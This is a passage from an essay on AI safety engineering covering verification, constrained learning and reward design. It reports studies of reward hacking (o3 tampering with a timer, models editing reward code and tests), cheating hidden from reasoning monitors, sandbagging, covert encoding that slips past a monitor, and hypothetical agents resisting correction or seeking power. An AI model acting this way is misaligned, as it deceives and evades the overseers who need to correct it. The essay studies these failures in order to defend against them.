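Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the trouble to an experiment on the wing, not to the MH-96. The experiment's motor, which nobody had tested for high altitude, began to arc at about 90,000 feet and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Ground controllers saw signs of a malfunction but kept telling Adams that the flight was going well. His main attitude display had two modes, and he seems to have confused them. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

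After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin and into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits, as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from this oscillation destroyed it. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, but according to NASA (2015), they had considered this harmless.

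The controller was therefore the direct cause of the break-up, but only one of several causes of the accident. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when the malfunctions appeared. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching off the MH-96 when he changed to manual control, as the procedure required.

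Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, modelling the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 failed in much the same way as the real one. A modern adaptive controller, whose stability proof allows for actuator limits, recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They claim that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such controllers. That claim is too strong, because they didn't simulate the confusing display or the decisions on the ground, and the fault they chose is only one possible effect of the arcing.

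NASA has since designed a more modest adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. It adjusts a conventional fixed-gain controller, strengthening its response when the rocket strays too far from its path and weakening it when unwanted oscillations appear. Engineers tested it on an F/A-18 jet in 2013, over more than 100 trajectories. Jeb Orr, who helped analyse the X-15 crash, warned that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the oscillation. An older method of approximate calculation can predict it.

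### Checking a trained network

A policy trained by feedback is usually a neural network with too many weights for anyone to find a Lyapunov function by hand. Verification tools instead calculate bounds on the network's output for a range of inputs.

Suppose two units in a network both compute max(0, x), and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero. But if x is between 0 and 1, a tool that bounds each unit separately can only show that the result is between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of x into ten equal pieces narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1. Better tools track how the units are related, but they still have to split difficult cases. With ten pieces for each input, a network with 5 inputs has 100,000 combinations to check, and one with 100 inputs has 10¹⁰⁰.

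The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs each, whereas a camera image has many thousands. For images, researchers usually check only small changes to a particular picture. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did this for networks with hundreds of millions of weights. Their method adds random noise to a picture many times and counts the network's answers, so the guarantee is statistical. It certified correct answers for 71% of pictures in a standard test, but only against tiny changes. Spread evenly over a picture, these changes amount to about a third of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

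Even a complete proof about a network covers only its outputs. An engineer could verify that a robot's network always commands a stop when the distance sensor reads less than half a metre, but proving that the robot never hits a wall also requires a model of its brakes and sensor.

With such a model, a second network can learn the Lyapunov function. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019), a solver searches for states where the candidate function fails to fall, and the network trains on each state the solver finds. Training ends when the solver proves that no such states remain in the chosen region. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to controllers that receive only sensor readings. One of its harder examples was a drone that moves in two dimensions, whose state is six numbers. It isn't clear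 what the state of a language-model agent would be, let alone what quantity should fall as the agent works.

### Penalties that adjust themselves

Constrained reinforcement learning doesn't need a model. The agent maximises its reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit d. In the corridor, a fall could have a cost of 1 and d could be 1/500. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ after each batch of trips:

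λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the average cost in the batch and η is a step size. The penalty λ rises while falls are too frequent, much as the adaptive controller's gain rises while there is a deviation, but unlike the gain, λ can also come down. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) made this connection in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They noted that such a rule tends to overshoot and oscillate, and they reduced this by adding other standard terms from control engineering.

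The agent has to exceed the limit before the penalty rises, so the method doesn't make training safe. The method also gets little information about rare accidents. If the robot falls on one trip in 500, 82% of batches of 100 trips will contain no falls.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) includes a theorem that bounds how far a single update can take an agent over its cost limit. The theorem is correct but offers little protection. With a discount of 0.99 and a typical restriction on the size of each update, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 1,400 times ε, where ε is the largest change in expected cost that the update can cause by changing the agent's behaviour at any one state. When Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested the method in 2019, it kept to its limits less well than methods that used simple adjustable penalties.

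Researchers have also applied such penalties to language models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a model with 7 billion weights under a constraint on harmfulness, and the share of harmful responses to its test prompts fell from about half to less than 3%. This large improvement does not prove that the model is safe, because the constraint applied to the average score from another network trained to imitate people's judgements of harm.

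### Counting whole trips

An engineer can also ignore how an agent works and count outcomes. If the chance of a fall on each trip is p, the chance of n trips without a fall is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.75%, this drops to 2.5% at about 490 trips. So after 490 trips without a fall, the engineer can say with 97.5% confidence that the chance of a fall is at most 0.75% per trip.

The estimate from 100 recorded moves reached almost the same limit, 1 in 134, at the same confidence. Those moves make up about 80 trips, so the model reduced the driving by about five sixths. Counting trips also takes some luck, because a robot that falls on average once in 820 trips has only a 55% chance of completing 490 without a fall.

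The gap is wider for the original specification of one fall in 500 trips. The model-based estimate would need about 1,400 moves, or roughly 1,100 trips, if slips continued at the observed rate. The engineer who counts falls would need about 12,400 trips if falls occurred at their true rate, and would see 15 falls. That many falls might be acceptable for a small robot, but not for a vehicle with passengers.

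In return, the trip count doesn't have to assume that slips are independent or equally likely in every cell. In the earlier example, a robot that slipped on half its moves near the stairs fell on 1 in 52 trips, although the model-based estimate of the risk was at most 1 in 134. Such a robot has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing 490 trips without a fall, so the trip count would almost certainly expose the problem.

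Both methods assume that conditions stay the same. If the floor gets wet, the engineer with a model can measure the new slip rate and recalculate, while the one who counts trips has to start again. The one who counts trips also has to start again if designers retrain the robot, because the old trips were made under the old policy. The engineer with a model can recalculate using the same slip rate. An agent that keeps learning after its test is therefore a particular problem for guarantees based on counting trips.

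*Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Thomas, da Silva et al., 2019) introduced Seldonian algorithms, which build such a test into the learning process. A user specifies what the system must avoid and the confidence level required. The algorithm chooses a candidate policy using part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution instead of returning the best policy available. One experiment adjusted insulin doses in a diabetes simulator, under the constraint that dangerously low blood sugar should not become more common.

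The algorithm can test a new policy using records from an old one. It weights each recorded trip by

Π π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

where each factor compares the two policies' probabilities of making the recorded choice. The transition probabilities cancel, as they do in policy-gradient methods, so the calculation doesn't need a model. But the weights can become extreme. If the old policy tossed a coin before each of 20 moves and the new one always makes a particular choice, only about one old trip in a million is relevant, and that trip has a weight of about a million.

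A developer can also undermine the guarantee by testing another policy after one fails. If 40 unsafe policies each have a 2.5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

The main difficulty for powerful agents is the number of trials needed. To show with 97.5% confidence that an agent causes a disaster in at most one task in a million, an engineer would need to run it on about 3.7 million representative tasks without a disaster.

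### Borrowing the agent's own model

An engineer could use Richens and colleagues' procedure to extract a transition function from a capable agent's choices, then give that function to a verifier. This would avoid the difficult job of building a world model by hand. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* instead proposes reading the model from the agent's internals. Engineers could then specify a goal using the model's own concepts, or discard the rest of the agent and train a new policy on the extracted model.

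Extracting a model from choices takes many questions, because the engineer has to offer a series of bets for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations, so with 50 goals for each, the engineer would ask 100,000 questions. A computer can manage that, but ten robots in ten corridors have about 10¹⁷ combinations. Even with only one question per combination, asking a million questions per second would take about 3,000 years. The engineer could question the robots separately, but only by assuming that they don't affect one another, which the engineer should be able to learn from the model.

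Rare events are a more basic problem, because bets on 50 attempts can't distinguish an event that never happens from one that happens up to 1.4% of the time. Suppose an oil patch occasionally makes the robot slide back two cells. The extracted model might give this event a probability of zero, and a verifier would then wrongly approve a shield that assumes the robot never slides more than one cell. A careful verifier would use 1.4% instead of zero, but the guarantee could then be very weak. Over 100 moves with this risk each, the chance of an accident could be as high as 75%. The theorem gives no guarantee for irreversible accidents.

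The procedure also relies on the agent to answer the engineer's questions as competently as it performs its real work. Questions about the number of slips in 50 attempts may be unlike anything in its training, so it could answer them badly. It could also answer misleadingly. If the corridor robot bet as though it slipped only 2% of the time, the verifier would calculate its chance of falling as about 1 in 120,000, when the real figure is 1 in 820.

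Language models can do something like this. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general tests. The models were following instructions, so the result shows that they can underperform selectively, not that they choose to. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could also distinguish evaluations from ordinary use much better than chance. An engineer can check an agent's answers about common events against recorded results, but the agent could answer those questions accurately and mislead the engineer only about events too rare or dangerous to test.

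Reading the model from the agent's internals would avoid relying on its answers. This requires the agent to have a single model that people can decode. The post argues that it probably will, because many parts of an advanced agent would use the same information and so need it in a consistent format. It acknowledges that the evidence from current networks is mixed, and warns that highly advanced agents may not be safe to study this way.

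Even a perfectly extracted model may be wrong about the world, for instance if the robot learned only on dry floors, and a verifier that uses the model will make the same mistakes. Extraction is therefore better suited to checking whether an agent acts consistently with what it has learned. It could expose a case like Leela's, where the network finds the right move but plays another. Engineers need evidence from outside the agent to find out whether the model is accurate.

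## What each design does when its goal is wrong

A proof that an agent meets its specification helps little if the specification is wrong. A more capable agent can make things worse, because it gets more of whatever it is aiming for.

Designers may write a reward function that also rewards behaviour they don't want. When an agent exploits this flaw, it is called reward hacking. In the extreme case, reward tampering, the agent interferes with the equipment that produces the reward. Even when the reward is sound, the agent may learn a different goal that earned the same reward during training, and follow that goal when conditions change. This is called goal misgeneralisation.

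### Two robots and a cabinet

Suppose the corridor robot makes deliveries all day. Each delivery takes five moves on average, including the drive back, and earns a reward of 1. The reward comes from a computer in a cabinet beside the corridor. If the robot spends ten moves at the cabinet, it can change a setting so that it earns 1 for every later move, whether or not it delivers anything.

Over H moves, honest work earns H/5 and tampering earns H − 10, so tampering earns more when H is above 12.5. A planner will make deliveries if it looks 12 moves ahead but go to the cabinet if it looks 13 moves ahead. Over 100 moves, tampering earns 90, compared with 20 for honest work. If its world model covers the cabinet, the planner can work this out and tamper on its first day. Months of good behaviour with 12-move plans would not show what the same robot would do with a longer horizon.

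A model-less robot has to find the trick by trying it. Suppose each of the ten moves is a choice between two actions, with no reward until the end. A robot that chooses at random will get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. Once training has given it the habit of making deliveries, it may choose at random on only one move in ten. Half of those choices will match its habit, so it departs from the habit on about one move in 20, and the chance of ten departures in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion. A trick that takes only two departures in a row is much easier to find, because the robot will make both about once in 400 attempts. If the robot does stumble on the cabinet, the large reward will strongly reinforce what it did.

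This protection is weaker if the agent has learned to plan internally, as the Sokoban agents did, because it might then put together a sequence of actions it has never tried.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested how the planning horizon affects an agent's behavior in a small grid world. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box per game. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, which increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. The researchers computed the agent's policy from a complete model of the grid, so the agent didn't have to discover the trick by accident. As they lengthened its horizon, it switched from pushing in one box to blocking the camera.

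### What the reward data leave open

The corridor planner's model included the fact that the cabinet setting controlled its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced agent would probably learn this on its own.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" gives the example of a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. From its past rewards, the agent may infer that reward depends on the number on the box, or on whatever number the camera sees. Both explanations fit the data perfectly if nobody has ever put anything between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera.

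Such a test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks it will probably fail. Suppose the corridor robot doubts that the cabinet controls its reward, and can return to work at once if the new setting makes no difference. A failed test uses up ten moves, enough for two deliveries. With 100 moves left, the test is worth trying if the robot puts the chance of success above 1 in 36, while with 10,000 moves left, a chance of 1 in 4,000 is enough.

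Cohen, Hutter and Osborne think the result could be catastrophic. People would try to repair the camera, so an agent that wanted to protect its reward would have a reason to stop them. It could always make itself a little safer by controlling more resources. The argument assumes that the agent plans over a long period, can generate hypotheses at least as well as a person, can test them with little effort, and is not strongly biased towards the explanation its designers intended. It also assumes that the agent could win a conflict with people.

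The argument applies most directly to a planner programmed to maximise predicted reward. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner questioned whether it applies to model-less agents. In policy-gradient training, reward changes the probabilities of actions, but the trained agent need not represent reward or pursue it. A robot that has only been rewarded for deliveries may just make deliveries, even if it learns that the cabinet exists. This is a good reply for agents with simple habits, but it is less reassuring for agents that understand how people train and score them.

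### Reward hacking by language models

Language-model agents sometimes find ways to raise their scores without doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 attempts at AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates differed mainly because o3 could see how the research tasks would be scored. One research task was to make a program faster. o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer.

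These agents can sometimes generalise from tricks they have learned to ones they haven't tried. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, such as flattering users and falsely marking items on a checklist as complete. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A model without this training never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts. The rate is low, and the researchers designed the training to encourage such behaviour, but the model did progress from small tricks to tampering, probably because its pretraining had already taught it how such code works.

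Penalising the tricks that people detect may only hide them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, studied an agent that had learned to make software tests pass without fixing the software. A monitor given the agent's written reasoning caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for one given only its actions. When the researchers also trained the agent to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it often went on cheating but stopped writing about it.

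### Goals that generalise wrongly

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a model-less agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid monsters, but it had learned the wrong goal, because the reward in training had never distinguished between reaching the coin and reaching the end.

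A planner can make the same mistake if it learns to predict reward. Suppose a green lamp hangs over the dock, and the robot's reward predictor has learned to recognise the lamp instead of the dock. If someone hangs another green lamp over the stairs, the robot may plan a route to the stairwell, even if it predicts the result of every move accurately. An engineer who thought of this case could at least test the predictor on a picture of a green lamp over the stairs. With a model-less robot, the engineer would have to infer the goal from the robot's behaviour or look for it in the robot's activations.

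The learned goal can also be broader than the behaviour that earned the reward. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as filling an essay with a keyword the grader was looking for. The models then cheated in new settings and tended to choose graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also gave some answers that had nothing to do with cheating, such as fantasies about ruling as a dictator. The researchers trained the models by imitation rather than reinforcement, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

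### LeCun's guardrail costs

LeCun's solution is to build the goal into a planner and prevent learning from changing it. The architecture he proposed in 2022 includes an "intrinsic cost" module, a fixed function that scores each predicted state for discomfort. Designers would add costs that act as guardrails, so that, with C_task for the job and C_guard for the danger, the planner minimises

Σ [C_task(s_t) + λ C_guard(s_t)]

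where λ sets the weight of the guardrail. Because the planner applies these costs every time it chooses an action, they also cover situations that never came up in training.

In the corridor, suppose an arrival is worth 1, a fall is worth −λ, and stopping to wait for help is worth 0. If the robot is at cell 1 and its model estimates the chance of a slip at 0.1, it will stop if λ is above about 8, so an engineer might set λ to 10. But if the model wrongly estimates the chance at 0.05, the robot will keep going, because it would stop only if λ were above 18. A shield would have stopped the robot in both cases. A guardrail cost is easier to outweigh, and it depends on both the model's probabilities and the chosen weight.

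In *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, Ivan Vendrov expected that agents would be easier to understand if this design became dominant. If engineers can decode the world model's states, they can check a plan for catastrophes before the agent carries it out. But he noted that LeCun had left the guardrail terms unspecified. He also expected that designers would be unable to predict whether the agent's behaviour was safe, because it would emerge from simple drives interacting with a complicated model.

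Safety would then depend heavily on testing, which gets expensive. Vendrov cites a rule of thumb that each additional "nine" of reliability costs ten times as much, so going from 99% to 99.999% would cost a thousand times as much. He also warns that the modules might not stay separate. If designers trained them together, the world model could start to influence decisions as well as predict, and its forecasts could mislead an engineer who inspected them.

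### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, accepts that a planner with a fixed cost function might be controllable. But in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that LeCun left out the hardest part, which is working out what to put in the function, and that nobody knows how to do this.

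Three of the costs LeCun suggested, hunger, pain and curiosity, would give an agent reasons to resist human control. An agent that avoids hunger, meaning a low battery, has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it. One that avoids pain has a reason to limit what people can do to it, and a curious one has a reason to escape dull work. Removing these three costs wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent that only wanted to design a better solar cell would also do better with more resources and no interruptions. This is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent similar reasons to seek power and avoid being switched off.

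LeCun also suggested drives that would make an agent kind, such as a low cost when it sees that people nearby are happy. The paper didn't explain how to compute that cost, so Byrnes worked out one possible version. People label video frames according to whether the humans in them are happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict the labels, then freeze it and install it in the cost module.

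He thinks this would fail in two ways. The network might misjudge scenes unlike any that people had labelled. It could give a high score to people who were strapped to beds and given heroin, if they kept thanking the robot. The agent also needs a learned critic to estimate the future cost of its plans, and the critic could be wrong about situations unlike those the agent has experienced. The planner would tend to exploit both errors, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent exploited flaws in its world model.

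Fixing the cost function doesn't prevent this. If the function can't change, the agent can't rewrite it, but neither can experience correct it.

In July 2026, Byrnes argued in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* that any method that chooses actions by reinforcement learning or by search would tend to produce ruthless agents, so his claim covers more than planners. He excludes today's language models because he thinks they get most of their abilities from imitating people. The more of an agent's behaviour comes from reward, the less this exception would apply to it.

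He thinks a solution may exist. *Reward Function Design* points to human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions lead to agents that are not ruthless. One of the two "sketchy plans" in his *My AGI safety research 2025 review 26 plans* (2025) is to work out how those instincts operate and build something similar into an AGI. A commenter on *We need a field of reward function design* doubted that any single number, however cleverly designed, could be a stable goal for a very capable agent. Human kindness is also imperfect evidence, because it developed among people of roughly equal power who could punish one another.

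### LeCun's position in late 2026

LeCun hasn't accepted that this is a serious danger. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that he considers the year's incidents with rogue agents "totally preventable". He told her the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the isolated systems in which companies test agents.

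At an event in Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun said that better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* that LeCun considers building jets more dangerous than developing AI, if AI has proper safety standards. He also said that AI will advance gradually in many fields, so no system will suddenly become powerful enough to rule over people.

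Gradual progress would give engineers time to find and correct bad cost functions, as they do with flaws in aircraft, if early failures were visible and survivable. But a planner that predicted people would correct it might have a reason to behave well until they no longer could. Byrnes also expects each correction to leave many other flaws for the planner to find.

LeCun's remark about the agents partly supports Byrnes. If the agents did exactly what people asked, and that included breaking into another company, then whoever wrote the request left out something important. Better sandboxes would contain that kind of mistake but wouldn't remove it. The incidents are also weak evidence about LeCun's own design, because they involved language models. The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes his company's promise of systems that are "controllable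 and safe", but neither side has yet been able to test a capable agent with guardrail costs.

### Judging the future by today's reward

One repair targets tampering directly. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues consider a planner that could change its own reward function. An ordinary planner scores each future state with the reward function that will be installed by then. They propose scoring every future state with the function installed now:

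R_now(s₁) + R_now(s₂) + … + R_now(s_H)

The corridor robot's present function assigns value to deliveries. If the robot spends ten moves at the cabinet and then goes back to work, it will make 18 deliveries in 100 moves instead of 20, so the trip isn't worth it. The new setting would give it a reward on every move, but the present function assigns no value to those rewards.

The repair requires a world model and a reward function that the agent can apply to predicted states. An agent that only learns from the rewards it receives can't use the repair, because after tampering it would learn from the false rewards. The repair also doesn't protect the reward function's inputs. If the function rewards each arrival that a dock sensor reports, the robot could still gain by making the sensor report false arrivals. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world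 instead of on raw sensor readings, but those beliefs have to be accurate.

A more serious objection is that such a robot may resist correction. Suppose it predicts that an operator will change its destination after 50 of the 100 moves. Its present function gives no points for deliveries to the new destination, so it expects to score 10. If it can hide from the operator by spending five moves, it can expect to score 19. Everitt and colleagues propose having the robot plan as if it will always follow its present function, whatever the operator does. It then expects 20 if it stays and 19 if it hides, so it has no reason to hide. The drawback is that its forecasts of its own behaviour are wrong by design, so it might load goods for the old destination a minute before the operator changes it.

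In either version, the robot will competently pursue whatever its current function rewards. The repair prevents it from replacing a good goal but does not correct a bad one.

### A sealed room

An agent has no reason to seek power in the outside world if it can't use that power until after its rewards are final. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent built around this idea, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

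BoMAI is a program on a computer in a sealed room. It prints text to a screen, and a human operator in the room types replies and gives it rewards. It plans only for the rewards of the current episode, using the world model to which it assigns the highest probability. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining rewards are zero. Nothing the operator then does outside can affect the rewards BoMAI was planning for.

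That holds only if it is also true in BoMAI's world model. The model might instead treat the reward as a number in the computer's memory, not as what the operator typed. BoMAI could then expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this model predicts the past as well as the correct one does. The same two explanations are possible with Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's camera.

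Cohen and colleagues deal with this by favouring models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A correct model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and update it afterwards, but the dangerous model has to track outside events during the episode. If this takes 100 more units and β is ½, the dangerous model starts with about 1/10³⁰ of the correct model's weight, other things being equal.

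They call a world model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that BoMAI caused during the episode. Their main safety theorem is

lim_{β→0} P(from some episode onward, every model BoMAI uses is benign) = 1

BoMAI is also proven to eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who sometimes takes over so that BoMAI can learn. The mentor takes over less often as time goes on.

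The theorem assumes that the room doesn't leak information, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that the true environment is among BoMAI's candidate models. It also assumes that dangerous models that predict accurately always need more memory than the correct one. As evidence for the memory assumption, the researchers found that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This falls well short of comparing two models of the whole world, but it shows that people can test the assumption.

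The theorem applies only "from some episode onward", which is a serious limitation because it puts no limit on how many dangerous episodes could come first. Cohen and colleagues reply informally that BoMAI would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, long before it had learned enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. BoMAI also can't run on any real computer, since it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. Cohen and colleagues compare it with the theory of perfect play in games, which came before practical chess programs.

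BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This reply seems right for threats but less so for bad advice. BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, so it could produce a persuasive design for a drug that doesn't work. The researchers don't consider such mistakes dangerous in the way a takeover would be, and they suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best arguments against its own proposal.

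### Approval instead of outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a similar idea for ordinary model-less training. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains an agent to maximise only

r_I + r_A

at each step. Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later on. The overseer has to judge each step before seeing its results. In the corridor, the robot would get no credit for a trip to the cabinet unless the overseer could see a good reason for it. The overseer wouldn't have to know what the cabinet does.

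Under this objective, an agent choosing a step provably has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, whereas an agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to influence all of them.

In one MONA experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for writing a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which bad programs could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.

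In another experiment, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing identical finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

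Judging steps in advance was essential. When the researchers instead based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model made the decision, the hidden signals came back. This result rules out the easiest way to automate the overseer.

MONA can't prevent tricks that take only one step. The model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, or flatter the overseer into approving a bad step. Farquhar and colleagues reply that such tricks are usually easier to detect than those that take several steps, and advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge.

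MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback, and in January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because those systems could do only limited harm. The incidents of 2026 weaken that reason.

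An agent may still plan after the incentive to do so is removed from its training. A language model that has learned from human text to pursue long-term aims may continue to do so, even if each step of its later training rewards only immediate results.

### A world model without a goal

Yoshua Bengio would remove the goal instead of repairing it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but doesn't try to change it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Neither receives rewards for what happens in the world. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build an honest AI of this kind, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

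People could use an AI that predicts but does not act for research, or as a guardrail for AI systems that do act. It would estimate the probability that each proposed action causes harm, and another program would block the action if the estimate was too high. Suppose a robot is about to go down a corridor, and the AI estimates a 90% chance that the floor is dry and a 10% chance that it is wet. The robot's chance of a fall is 1 in 820 on a dry floor and 1 in 85 on a wet one, so the average is about 1 in 440. This exceeds the limit of one fall in 500 trips, so the guardrail would stop the robot. A system that relied only on the most probable theory, that the floor is dry, would have allowed the trip.

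The proposal assumes that training for accurate prediction doesn't produce a goal. This is more plausible than assuming the same of an agent trained by reward, but predictions can affect what happens. Forecasting a bank run may cause one, so training that rewards accuracy could favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Designers can reduce this risk by scoring forecasts only on data the system couldn't have influenced.

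The Scientist AI is also easy to turn back into an agent. A program could use it to find which of a thousand actions is most likely to make money, carry out that action, and repeat the process. This is the planner from the corridor, with the Scientist AI as its world model. The system's makers can restrict access to it, but they can't make its knowledge useless for planning.

Companies may also prefer agents because agents do more work. Bengio and colleagues reply that the guardrail would let people use agents more safely. To do that, the guardrail would have to predict the effects of an agent's plans, even though the agent might have more information about the task. The guardrail would also need a definition of harm, and a poor definition would leave the same loophole as the hospital robot's injury records.

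## Risk analysis when no proof is available

Nobody has proved that a general-purpose AI agent is safe, and some researchers argue that nobody can, whatever the agent's design. Their theorems are correct, but they don't rule out proofs that particular systems are safe. Without such a proof, developers have to judge the risk from incomplete evidence. Model-based agents usually provide more of that evidence, although many of the best safeguards work equally well for model-less agents.

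### A robot with an unsolved problem

Suppose the corridor robot waits at cell 1 and tests whether each even number, starting from 4, is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that isn't, it drives down the stairs. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but they haven't proved it. So nobody knows whether this robot, given unlimited time and memory, would ever fall, even though its program is only a few lines long.

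A checker that could judge every possible robot program would have to settle this problem, along with every other problem about whether a search ever ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1951, showing that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no method can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that Rice's theorem applies to whether an agent ever acts outside its set of safe actions.

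*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) applies the same reasoning to machines far more intelligent than people. To contain such a machine, a control system would have to block its actions whenever they would harm people and allow them otherwise. The paper describes a program that runs another program to the end and then harms people. To predict the harm, the control system would have to determine whether the other program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in every case. The paper assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so it concludes that no algorithm could contain such a machine perfectly. At best, the control system would make mistakes at some small rate.

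### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The standard reply is that engineers only need a proof about the program they build, not a method that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, compares this with mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

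A checker can also return "don't know", and engineers can refuse to run any program that gets this result. They will reject some safe programs this way, but they won't approve an unsafe one.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers verify software by restricting what it can do, but they think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for hard problems such as epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that an AI can do useful work without running arbitrary programs, and that designers could build one that doesn't run them.

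Restricting the machine's actions may work better than restricting its calculations. If the engineer adds the shield described earlier, which stops the robot at cell 1, the robot can test numbers forever without falling. The proof doesn't depend on what the search finds, so it would hold for any program the robot ran.

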